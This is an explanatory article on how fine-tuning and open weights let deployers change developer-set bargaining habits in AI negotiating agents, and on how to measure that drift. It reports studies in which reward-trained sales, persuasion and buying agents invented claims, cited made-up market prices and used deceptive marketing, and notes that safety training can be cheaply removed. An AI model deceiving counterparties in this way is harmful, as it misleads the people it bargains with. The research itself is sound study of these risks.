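# Fine-tuning access, open weights and how long developer-set bargaining behaviour lasts in AI agents

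## What the developer sets and who can change it

AI agents, programs that use a language model to act for people and firms, have started to buy, sell and agree terms. How an agent bargains depends partly on its instructions and partly on habits the underlying model learned in training. The developer, the company that builds the model, can shape those habits, for example by training the model to turn down an opening demand or to avoid carrying out threats. But others often train the model further, and this can weaken or reverse those habits.

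Suppose a developer trains a purchasing agent that controls a budget to refuse a supplier's first price and bargain from there. A wholesaler using the agent finds it too stiff with long-standing suppliers and trains it further on a few thousand friendly sales conversations. The agent then accepts opening prices it used to refuse, although nobody at the wholesaler intended this, and suppliers find out only if they happen to ask for more. The example is invented, but Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) produced both changes in a laboratory game about money. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, they report that training on 842 example replies taught one small model to refuse on the first turn, and that training on persuasive dialogues removed most of this behaviour from another model.

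The wholesaler here is the deployer, the firm that uses a model as its agent, and the supplier is the counterparty. A bargaining disposition is a stable tendency in how the agent bargains, such as refusing first demands.

Developers have a reason to care about these dispositions beyond pleasing the deployer, because some bargaining failures hurt both sides. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a test case in which a bottle of cologne cost the seller $23.24 and the buyer had a budget of $56. Any price in between would have suited both, so failing to agree would have lost them $32.76 of possible gain. Threats can do more harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice announces that she will spend $100 on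 advertisements against Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob refuses and Alice goes ahead, she is $100 poorer and his business suffers.

A developer might want an agent that seldom walks away from a workable deal, or one with a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats towards something its owner does not mind losing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a surrogate goal works only if the other side believes the agent has it. The same is true of other dispositions meant to influence the other side. For example, an agent's reputation for ignoring threats will not deter someone who suspects that the deployer has trained it to respond to them. Deployers may have their own reasons to retrain an agent, since a firm can profit from one that bargains harder, even if it loses a few deals.

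### How training puts a disposition into a model

A language model is a large neural network. Its weights are the learned numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next, and together they determine what text the model produces for a given input. A tendency to refuse a first demand exists only as an effect of these numbers, since no line of code specifies it.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few deployers could repeat the process.

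Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. With examples, the trainer supplies inputs paired with the desired replies, and training adjusts the model's weights until similar replies become likely. For the purchasing agent, the input might be a supplier's opening demand and the reply a polite refusal.

Fine-tuning by reward needs no model answers. The agent negotiates many times, a formula scores each outcome, and training makes the moves that led to high scores more frequent. Liu and colleagues trained a buyer this way. For a completed deal the score was

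reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

The training score was zero for a negotiation that ended without a deal and minus one for an offer above the budget. On the bottle of cologne, the untrained model paid its full $56 budget, which scores zero. The trained model paid $30, which scores (56 − 30) / (56 − 23.24), or about 0.79. The formula contains no instruction to open low or hold out, and no term for the seller's losses. It gives a failed deal the same score as paying the whole budget. A deployer who trains on such a score can change a developer's settings without looking at them.

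Neither method requires anyone to change all the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, or adapter. The weights of a network sit in large tables of numbers, called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. (In practice a constant scales the product BA.) B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves as it did before, and training then changes only the numbers in A and B.

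In OpenAI's GPT-3, the largest model that Hu and colleagues tested, a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. A rank-4 adapter for that matrix has 2 × 12,288 × 4 = 98,304 numbers, about one for every 1,500 in the original. Across all 175 billion of the model's weights, the trainable part can be as small as 0.01%, or about 17.5 million numbers. In one configuration, the file to store shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Memory use during training falls less, because the frozen model must still be held in memory. Training GPT-3 took 350 gigabytes of memory with an adapter and 1.2 terabytes without one.

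An adapter also leaves little trace in use. Once the deployer adds BA to W, the model has the same shape and speed as the original. A deployer who has kept the adapter can subtract BA to restore the original weights.

Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites this result among several like it. The experiment targeted the model's refusal of harmful requests, so the figure does not measure the cost of changing a bargaining disposition. But it is low enough that cost alone seems unlikely to stop a firm that wants to protect its purchasing budget.

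### Three levels of access

What a deployer can do with these methods depends on how the developer provides the model. Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of access, from a fully private model to one released with its data and code. For bargaining dispositions, three levels cover most of the differences that matter.

| Access | What the deployer can change | What the developer can see | What the developer can later withdraw |
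|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | Instructions and surrounding software | Requests and replies | The model, or the customer's account |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Also the weights, within limits the provider sets | Also the training data and the trained model | Further training, and the trained model itself |
| Open weights | Everything | Only what others choose to disclose | Future releases and support; no existing copies |

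If the wholesaler could only prompt the purchasing agent, it could still tell the agent to be friendlier, or even to accept any first demand below $1,000. The agent might comply, but its weights would not change, and its old disposition would return once the instruction was removed. The developer can change the model for everyone at once. OpenAI did so when it reversed an April 2025 update of GPT-4o that outside evaluators found to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use the episode to show what control over a closed model allows. That control also means that an agent's bargaining can change when neither its deployer nor its counterparty has done anything.

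Hosted fine-tuning lets customers train a model on the provider's machines. The customer uploads data and can then use the altered model, but the provider keeps the weights and decides what kinds of training are possible. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's service. Ideally, they would have trained it towards a chosen probability of giving in to a threat, but the service accepted only pairs of inputs and outputs, so they had to use sampled replies instead.

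The data passes through the provider, so the provider can screen it against its usage rules, a practice called moderation, and test the resulting model. It may still fail to recognise a problem. The persuasive dialogues that Sadab and colleagues used, for example, had no hostile content but also had almost no refusals.

Providers withdraw access at this level in the ordinary course of business. Under OpenAI's retirement schedule, a fine-tuned model shuts down with its base model. The company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster shutdown. It is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never used the service lost the ability to start training jobs. Inactive organisations lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs after 6 January 2027.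 Models they have already trained keep running until the base model retires.

For a developer that wants its settings to last, retiring a model acts as a reset, because customers' fine-tuned versions disappear and the replacement comes with whatever disposition the developer has given it. The reset is complete only when every host has retired the model. OpenAI plans to shut down the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, but Microsoft, which offers fine-tuning of the same version through its Foundry service, has listed 31 March 2027 as the end date for deployments.

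When a model's weights are open, anyone can download them, run them on private machines and train them on any data or reward without going through a provider. A developer can publish filters alongside the model to check its inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for a user with the weights to disable. The developer also cannot monitor what users do with their copies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI cannot roll back those copies as it did GPT-4o. Websites that host a model can take it down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle to casual misusers, but copies stored elsewhere survive, and users can ignore a corrected version.

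Open models also limit what a provider of closed models can achieve by being strict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier. A deployer who dislikes a host's restrictions on bargaining can therefore switch to an open model and lose fairly little capability. Whether to release weights depends on much else too, including research access and the spread of power.

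### Capabilities, dispositions, defaults and rules

A capability is something a model can do, and a disposition is something it tends to do. Working out a seller's likely lowest price is a capability. Any model that can write a sentence can refuse the seller's first price, so whether it does is a matter of disposition.

The game that Sadab and colleagues ran shows that an agent can lack the tendency to refuse at the outset and still be able to protect its money. Fifteen agents each held $100 and received the same instruction to keep as much of it as possible while another agent asked for money. Their rates of refusing the first request ran from 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 100% for Grok-4.1-Fast. Gemini-2.5-Flash nevertheless gave away only about 11% of its money overall, because its first concessions were small. Part of the spread may reflect how seriously each model took the instruction,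 which would also be a difference in tendency. The researchers raise this possibility but did not test it with a neutral prompt.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them, and a little further training on a relevant task can bring a hidden capability back. On that account, an agent that has learned to refuse first demands is still able to accept them, and brief retraining could undo the developer's work.

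For some dangerous capabilities, a developer can leave the relevant knowledge out of pretraining. Casper and colleagues judge that removing data on whole fields of science or engineering can build more durable safeguards, but that filtering aimed at simpler propensities, such as refusing harmful requests, does not. Bargaining dispositions look more like these propensities. A developer could not make an agent hold firm on the first turn by removing a body of facts from its training data, and an agent that had never learned how people concede would be of little use in closing a deal.

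A developer-set disposition is a default if it holds only until someone with access chooses to change it. Replacing it, by further training or by editing the weights, is an override. A rule is stronger because the developer can detect a breach and act on it. Suppose a developer announces that agents built on its model must not carry out threats. While it hosts the model, it can reject training data that teaches the opposite, test the retrained agent before releasing it to the customer, and close the account of a customer who persists. It can also run a separate program that blocks threatening actions whatever the model outputs. Once the weights are public, the developer can keep the ban as a licence condition and might sue over a violation it somehow learned of, but it could not stop the training itself.

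## Defining and measuring a bargaining disposition

A developer can tell whether a customer has overridden a default only if it recorded what the default was. A wish such as "bargain safely" gives it nothing to compare, because two people could read the same negotiation and disagree about whether the agent complied. A testable statement names the situation the agent faces, the behaviour to count, the measure that sums up the counts, and the drift the developer will tolerate before it treats the disposition as changed. For the wholesaler's purchasing agent, three such statements might look like this (the figures are invented):

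| Wish | Situation | Behaviour | Measure | Tolerated drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold firm on price | A supplier opens 20% above the market price | The agent raises its own offer | Share of the gap the agent has closed by each turn | 5 percentage points at any turn |
| Keep workable deals alive | Some price would suit both sides | The agent ends the talks | Share of such talks it ends | 3 points |
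| Treat a harmless threat like a harmful one | Two threats with the same demand and the same cost to the threatener | The agent meets the demand | Gap between the two rates of giving in, scenario by scenario | 5 points on average |

The situation includes the agent's instructions. In early trials by Oesterheld and colleagues, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. To get more varied behaviour, the researchers wrote a long prompt telling the model always to give in to highly effective threats and never to silly ones. The rates they then measured describe the model combined with that prompt. A developer who tests an agent before and after a customer's training has to keep the instructions the same to distinguish the effects of retraining from those of a reworded prompt.

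A measured rate could also reflect the opponent more than the agent. Sadab and colleagues were able to separate the two influences in their money game because each of the fifteen agents met every other one in both roles. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variance in the amount handed over, and the identity of the agent asking for it explained 2%. These figures changed to 22% and 4% when the researchers excluded the three holders that gave away almost nothing and the two models the team had trained to persuade. This is decent evidence that willingness to part with money is a property of the agent, but it does not cover threats, which the rules of the game forbade.

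### Concessions and walking away

The simplest measure of concession is how far the agent's own offer has moved by each turn. Final outcomes alone can mislead. In the money game, the holder gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%, which the average loss of about $21 does not show. The size of the first concession predicted much more. The holder went on to lose everything in 4% of games when the first concession was $5 or less, 80% when it was between $25 and $50, and 95% when it was above $50. Recording offers turn by turn therefore reveals the risk of a total loss early, and the rate of refusing on the first turn is a quick test for the same reason.

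Sadab and colleagues used a second language model to extract the numbers from the conversation. It read every reply twice and noted any sum the holder had committed. The two readings matched on 98.4% of 8,882 turns. On 60 turns drawn at random, the model's figures differed from those of human annotators by $0.22 on average, while two annotators differed from each other by $0.10. Errors of that size matter little to a developer looking for a drift of several dollars.

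Two agents can also reach the same price by different routes. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, fit a curve to each side's offers:

offer in round x = d + b · tanh(ax − c)

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. So b is half the distance the offers could travel, d is the midpoint, a is the pace and c sets when the movement comes. From the pace and the number of rounds, T, they calculate a Concession-Rigidity Index:

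CRI = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| T)

Here 1.32/|a| is roughly the number of rounds in which the offers move fastest. In a six-round negotiation, a pace of 1 gives an index of 0.78, which describes an agent that holds its position, concedes in a burst and then holds again. A pace of 0.25 gives 0.12, which describes an agent that concedes steadily throughout. The negotiations that Shah and colleagues studied lasted only about five or six rounds. A curve with four adjustable numbers will fit that few offers easily, so a good fit is weak evidence that the curve describes how the agent bargains. For talks that short, the raw offers are a safer measure than the index.

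A concession can be good bargaining, as when a buyer accepts later delivery in return for a lower price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) points out that outcome measures cannot distinguish this kind of trade from general accommodation. It proposes tracking how far the agent's offer on each issue moves towards what the agent believes the other side wants, and considering this alongside the value the agent secures for itself.

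Averages can also hide the games with the largest losses. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) therefore reports the share of games in which an agent over-concedes, which training reduced from 17.3% to 13.6%. The share in which the agent strongly protected its own value rose from 17.3% to 24.2%. A firm whose agent controls a budget may care more about the over-conceding games than about the mean, and can set a tolerance for how often they occur.

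Walk-away rates need dividing before they mean anything. An agent that leaves when every offer is worse than no deal has done its job, and one that leaves a workable deal has destroyed value. The simulated counterpart in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, has a rule that keeps the two apart. It can leave only from the halfway round onwards, and only when the agent's current offer is worse for it than its reservation value, the least it would accept. The chance that it leaves in a given round is then

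σ(−4.5 + 30 × shortfall + 1.5 × clock)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and the clock runs from 0 at the halfway round to 1 at the last. With an offer that falls short by 0.10 on the benchmark's scale, the counterpart leaves 18% of the time at the halfway round and 50% of the time at the last one. It never leaves workable terms, so if someone does walk out on them, it was the agent under test.

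An agent may not follow its instructions about when to leave a negotiation, so measuring its disposition requires counting how often it leaves. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) tested a freight broker against carriers with set personalities, two of which were supposed to quit at round eight or nine. It reports that carriers run by language models reached agreement more often in these two roles than carriers run by fixed rules. The likely reason is that the models sometimes stayed past their limit.

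### What a surrogate goal has to do

The basic measure of how an agent responds to threats is the probability that it meets the demand. A lower probability is not always better, because some threats are credible and, if carried out, would harm the agent's owner far more than meeting the demand would. A surrogate goal changes what the threats target but not this probability.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea of surrogate goals to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an agent, Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. She adds a strong wish that nobody create a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. An extortionist can now threaten to create the sphere instead of threatening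 to kill her. Alice may still hand over the money, but if she refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, he only makes a harmless metal sphere.

Oesterheld and colleagues replaced the sphere with burned money. In their example, Alice and Bob are in a dispute over the local market. Suppose Bob's agent considers it exactly as bad for Alice to burn $100 of her own money as to spend $100 on the hostile advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. If Bob's agent refuses her demand and she carries out the threat, his business is unharmed.

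The equality has to be close. If the agent gives in less often to the burning threat, Alice has a reason to go back to the advertisements. If it gives in more often, Bob pays more than he would have without the surrogate goal. Baumann calls this property threatener-neutrality, meaning that the surrogate goal makes threatening Bob neither more nor less attractive.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* defines the property in a form that a tester can check. An agent's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the agent is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible ordinary threat that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 1.25, Bob's agent would yield as readily to a threat to burn $80 as to a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertising. An α above 1 compensates Alice for the risk that the agent does not really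 have the goal. Tests run by the developer alone cannot remove this credibility problem. The definition covers only the agent's behaviour, so a tester need not settle whether a language model cares about anything.

Baumann adds that the surrogate goal should not interfere with anything else. Bob, for example, does not want an agent that spends his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Baumann also notes that an agent may want to remove its surrogate goal, because the goal invites threats of its own. A firm deploying the agent could easily want to remove it too. If the firm finds its agent paying strangers not to burn their own money, it may take this for a fault and train the goal away.

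### Installing a surrogate goal in a language model

To test whether language models could acquire such a goal, Oesterheld and colleagues built 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company, ScamCo, demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, at a stated cost to ScamCo, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of money. Each scenario also includes a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, to detect models that yield to anything phrased as a threat.

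The team compared four methods. In the simplest, they prompted the model to treat burning $1,000 as identical to spending $1,000 on harming the user.

The fine-tuning experiment used 69 scenarios to train GPT-3.5 and the other 32 to test it. In the training data, replies to surrogate threats had to give in as often as the original model gave in to the matching ordinary threats. If the original model gave in to an ordinary threat two times out of ten, the replies to its surrogate version had to contain two concessions for every eight refusals. The data also included ordinary threats, to keep the model's response to them unchanged, and refusals of pointless threats.

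The third method, a kind of scaffolding, left the weights unchanged and put software around the model. The software prompts the model to check whether a text contains a threat by someone to burn their own money. If so, the model rewrites the text, replacing that threat with an ordinary one of equal cost, and responds to the new version as it normally would. The fourth method used the same three steps with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

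Their main measure compares two probabilities in each scenario and averages over scenarios:

average of (p_after,surrogate − p_before,ordinary)²

The first term is the chance that the model gives in to the surrogate threat after the intervention, and the second is the chance that it gives in to the ordinary threat before the intervention. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling. A model that gives in 20 percentage points too often in half the scenarios and 20 points too rarely in the rest has an average error of zero, but an average squared error of 0.04.

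Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so the researchers sampled 20 replies per scenario, and that introduces a bias. Suppose both true rates are 50%. Chance alone will usually make the two samples differ, and the squared difference will average 0.025, which looks like a gap of 16 points. The researchers subtract the amount that chance is expected to contribute, which for observed rates p and q from 20 replies each is

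p(1 − p)/19 + q(1 − q)/19

If a model gave in to the ordinary threat 12 times out of 20 and to the surrogate threat 8 times out of 20, the raw squared difference is 0.04. Subtracting the correction of about 0.025 leaves 0.015, which corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points instead of 20. The corrected figure can fall below zero when the two samples are nearly the same. The estimate for any single scenario is noisy, so it is useful only when averaged over many scenarios.

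Fine-tuning came closest to the target, followed closely by three-step scaffolding, and the prompt did much worse. A true value of 0.001 on this measure corresponds to a typical gap of about 3 points. Fine-tuning also worked better on the model's own replies than on replies from the stronger GPT-4. The scaffolding worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

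Fine-tuning and scaffolding both left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the prompt did not. The methods differed more when there was no threat. The team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for other reasons, such as an accident or an art performance, and measured how much each method changed the model's readiness to step in. Scaffolding shifted it by 1 to 5 points, depending on the model. The prompt shifted it by a little over 5 points when the model reasoned in writing first and by more than 10 when it did not. Fine-tuning shifted it by about 9 points. Although fine-tuning best matched the target behaviour, the researchers prefer scaffolding overall because it changed behaviour less in these scenarios.

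Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on general ability, as measured by tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but Claude 3 Opus scored much worse with it, mostly because it refused more questions.

The team did its fine-tuning in April 2024, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations behind current systems. A newer model might follow the long prompt well enough to close much of the gap, so the ranking of methods is less reliable than the way they were measured. DiGiovanni plans to evaluate current models on related bargaining ideas, first in chat and then with agents that negotiate through other agents. He expects that clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts.

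### From installation to survival

Oesterheld and colleagues measured whether they had installed the disposition, but they did not train the models further to see whether it survived. In their conclusion, they propose work on decisions with several steps, on more than two parties and on threats without an obvious harmless counterpart, but do not mention later training.

Their measure can serve that purpose, but a developer needs to make two comparisons, one between the original and retrained models and one between the two kinds of threat in the retrained model. Suppose an agent originally gives in to 30% of ordinary threats and 30% of surrogate threats, and a customer's training raises both rates to 70%. The squared difference between the original and retrained models is 0.16, a large drift, while the squared difference between the two kinds of threat in the retrained model is zero. The surrogate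 goal still deflects threats, although the agent has become much easier to extort. If training instead leaves the ordinary rate at 30% and cuts the surrogate rate to 5%, the agent gives in less often, but threateners have a reason to return to harmful threats.

With scaffolding, the same model answers both ordinary and rewritten threats, so training that makes it more or less willing to give in should change how often it gives in to both kinds together, provided it can still recognise and rewrite the threats. The study did not test this advantage. The scaffolding is separate from the weights, however, so running the model without it removes the surrogate goal at once. This gives providers a reason to keep the scaffolding on their own servers.

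### How many games a test needs

Small tests miss moderate drift. To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, a common approximation for the number of games per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. Suppose the original agent concedes in 50% of games and the retrained one in 60%. Then n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385 games for each model and 770 in all. A rise to 70% would take 91 games per model, and a rise to 55% about 1,560.

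The formula assumes independent games. Twenty replies to the ScamCo scenario are not independent, because whatever makes a model yield to ScamCo once will tend to make it yield again. If replies within a scenario have a correlation of 0.1, a test with 20 replies per scenario needs 2.9 times as many games, or roughly 1,120 per model. Testing both models on the same scenarios reduces this number somewhat, since part of the shared variation cancels.

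Finding no difference in a test doesn't show that the disposition survived, because the test may be too small to detect a change. To support a claim of survival, the developer has to rule out any drift larger than its tolerance. Sadab and colleagues used this method to compare appeals on behalf of one person with appeals on behalf of a group, each made in half of their games. Holders gave away 19.8% of their money when the appeal was for one person and 22.0% when it was for a group. The researchers ran two one-sided tests, one against a large rise and one against a large fall, with a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50. The results passed at that tolerance but would have failed at 0.15, so a developer who sets the tolerance after seeing the data can choose whether the results pass.

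For the agent that concedes in half its games, a test needs about 430 games per model to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate has stayed within ten percentage points, assuming it has not changed. Rare behaviour is harder to rule out, because an agent that carries out a threat in 1% of opportunities still has about a 5% chance of carrying out none in 300.

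## What ordinary customer training does to bargaining behaviour

Most customers who fine-tune a model want a better sales assistant, a more convincing fundraiser or a buyer that saves them money. They may not know that the developer set a bargaining default, let alone want to remove it. Yet researchers who trained models for purposes like these found large changes in how readily the agents refuse, concede and close deals. Some of these changes were side effects, while in other cases harder bargaining was the aim. Most of the models they trained have between 4 and 14 billion weights, far fewer than leading systems, where the changes may be larger or smaller.

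### Training an agent to persuade

The largest side effect appeared in a game run by Sadab and colleagues, in which a requester had up to ten turns to raise money from a holder with $100. Fifteen agents played 1,049 games. The team had fine-tuned two of the agents to persuade, as a firm might when building a fundraising or sales assistant.

One of the models began as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. The researchers trained an adapter for it on 8,000 persuasive dialogues from public collections, covering charity, health, finance and five other fields. The model took the persuader's part in every dialogue, so the data contained almost no refusals. It then played both roles in the game, with the same prompts and fourteen opponents as the original model.

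As a holder, the original model gave away 12.4% of its money on average, and the fine-tuned version gave away 83.5%. The chance of giving something on the first turn rose from 14% to 71%. Each agent wrote private notes before replying. In the fine-tuned model's notes, words such as "help" and "generous" were about twice as common as in the original's, and words such as "refuse" and "verify" were two-thirds less common.

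The training added little persuasive skill. As a requester, the fine-tuned model raised 19.8% of its opponents' money, against 9.1% for the original, but technical failures left half of the original's games in this role at zero. Excluding those games, the original raised about 18%. A team that tested only the skill it was training would have seen a small improvement and missed the collapse in the other role.

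The result has weaknesses, some of which the researchers point out. They compared only one fine-tuned model with its original. The other fine-tuned model gave away 43.0%, but they never tested the model it was built from, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights. They also had no control set of dialogues that included refusals, so the missing refusals may not be the whole cause. When preparing the data, they removed hedging and added a short empathetic opening to most of the model's lines, which could also have softened its bargaining.

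The two versions also ran on different setups, the original Qwen3-8B through a commercial service and the fine-tuned version locally in compressed form. This could have affected the results, because a 4-billion-weight model from the same family that had not been fine-tuned, also run locally and compressed, gave away 94.8% in a separate test. That model was smaller and faced different opponents, so the comparison proves little, but running both versions of the 8B model the same way would have removed the doubt.

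### Training an agent to refuse

Sadab and colleagues ran the opposite experiment on that 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They trained it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. The training examples were 842 replies by Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, from 138 games in which these models, playing as holders, had kept all their money.

Before training, the small model gave away everything in 92% of its games, usually within two or three turns. Training cut its average loss from 94.8% to 1.0%, and it then kept the full $100 in 98% of games. The researchers also distilled a better requester from the same base model. This requester took 99.0% of the money from the untrained holder but only 2.1% from the trained one.

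The only opponents in this test were two versions of the same 4-billion-weight model, so stronger requesters might have done better. The holder in this game also receives nothing for its money, so an agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A purchasing agent also has to accept good offers, and the experiment does not show whether the distilled model still could.

### Testing the first turn

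Because both kinds of training changed the opening reply so much, the researchers propose a quick check. The tester puts the agent in the role it will have when deployed, gives it a plausible opening request and records whether it concedes anything. About twenty such requests are enough to rank agents fairly well by how much they later lose.

The researchers estimated each agent's first-turn refusal rate from a few of its games and compared that rate with the agent's losses in its remaining games. They used a rank correlation, which is −1 when agents that refuse more always lose less and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The correlation was −0.65 with five games per agent and −0.74 with twenty, and it was barely stronger with forty.

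A high refusal rate is a better guide to losses than a low one. Every holder that refused at least 75% of first requests gave away less than 13% of its money overall, but some that seldom refused, such as Gemini-2.5-Flash, also lost little. The refusal rate is a poor guide to the exact loss. Predictions of each agent's losses from a line fitted to the other fourteen were off by 14.6 percentage points on average.

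Holders that first conceded on turn one lost 38.5% on average, and those that first conceded later lost 41.6%, so an initial refusal did not protect agents that gave way later. The check works because agents in this group that refuse at the start tend to keep refusing. It would miss an agent that a customer had trained to decline the first request and accept the second, so a developer who relies on it should sometimes continue the conversation past the first refusal.

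Twenty requests would easily be enough to detect a change like the one in Qwen3-8B, which would refuse, on average, about 17 of them before the persuasion training and 6 after it. They would be too few to detect a modest drift, since detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 86% to 76% takes about 240 games per model, by the formula for comparing two rates. The researchers also drew their opening requests from tournament games rather than from a fixed set, which a developer would probably use.

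### Training an agent for profit

Some customers want a harder bargainer and train for one directly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* describes how Microsoft researchers did this with a method called SocialRL. They trained a model with 4 billion weights in six settings, including price haggling, a job interview and calendar scheduling. After each negotiation, the model received a score for how well the outcome served the person it represented.

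The change is easiest to see among buyers haggling over items from the classified-ads website Craigslist. Each buyer had a private target price below the seller's listing price. The untrained model opened below its target in 3% of games. Training on examples of good bargaining raised this to 71%, and further training by reward raised it to 78%. For an item listed at $275 with a target of $209, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected $250 and settled at $190.

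Training on examples also cut the share of messages in which the buyer mentioned its target price from 52.7% to 1.0%. These changes are improvements for the buyer's owner. But if the developer had set a default of moderate opening offers, the training would remove it, and sellers used to the old agent would face much lower bids.

Training in one setting changed behaviour in others too. Training on Craigslist haggling raised the model's score in a different price negotiation from 0.174 to 0.491, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on calendar scheduling lowered the haggling score from 0.318 to 0.167 and the job-interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. A customer who fine-tunes an assistant to arrange meetings has no obvious reason to check whether the way it bargains over prices has changed.

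Liu (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller on its economic results. The seller learned to look for buyers with larger budgets instead of focusing on the current highest bidder. It captured substantially more of the available gain than leading models, including from buyers with negotiating styles that were not in its training.

Agents trained for results may also say more false things. The Craigslist buyers had no information about comparable sales, yet after training on examples, nearly 30% of their messages cited market prices or comparable items. Some of these were invented. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), simulated training for sales success raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

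In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play a prosecutor trying to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence from historical London trials. The reward was almost entirely the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction. After 100 training steps, the prosecutors facing a sceptical juror went from about one invented claim per game to more than six. Invented claims also became more common in a house-selling task that the models had not trained on.

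The researchers then compared 8,800 games to see which tactics were associated with larger shifts in the juror's view, allowing for differences between cases and prompts. False information, distorted evidence and pressure on the juror were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but logical argument was also associated with it. Training rewarded both kinds of tactic alike, so it strengthened whichever ones the model could use most easily. A customer who rewards a sales agent only for closed sales would create the same problem.

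### When imitation and reward pull in opposite directions

SocialRL offers some support for the simple rule that imitation makes agents agreeable and reward makes them tough. In a game where two campers divide food, water and firewood, training the agent to imitate examples raised the share of games in which it conceded too much from 17.3% to 29.4%, while training by reward lowered it.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found the reverse. They studied a buyer with a secret maximum price and a seller with a secret minimum. Two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, first imitated transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself. They then trained by reward against GPT-4.1. These were some of the results against GPT-4.1:

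| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer: share of the available gain when it made a deal | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| 14B seller: workable deals it closed | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| 8B seller: sales below its own minimum when no price suited both sides | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

Imitation training made the models more selective. They got better terms, but the 14B seller missed about half of the deals it could have made, either by walking away or by running out of time. Reward training then pushed the models back towards closing deals. Against o3-mini, which they had not faced in training, the 8B seller sold below its minimum in 6.5% of the cases where no acceptable deal was possible, up from 4.0% before any training.

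Bergemann and colleagues attribute the loss-making deals to the reward. An agent earned its share of the gain from a profitable deal, but zero for either making no deal or making one at a loss, so it had no incentive to walk away from a bad deal. They suggest adding a penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit.

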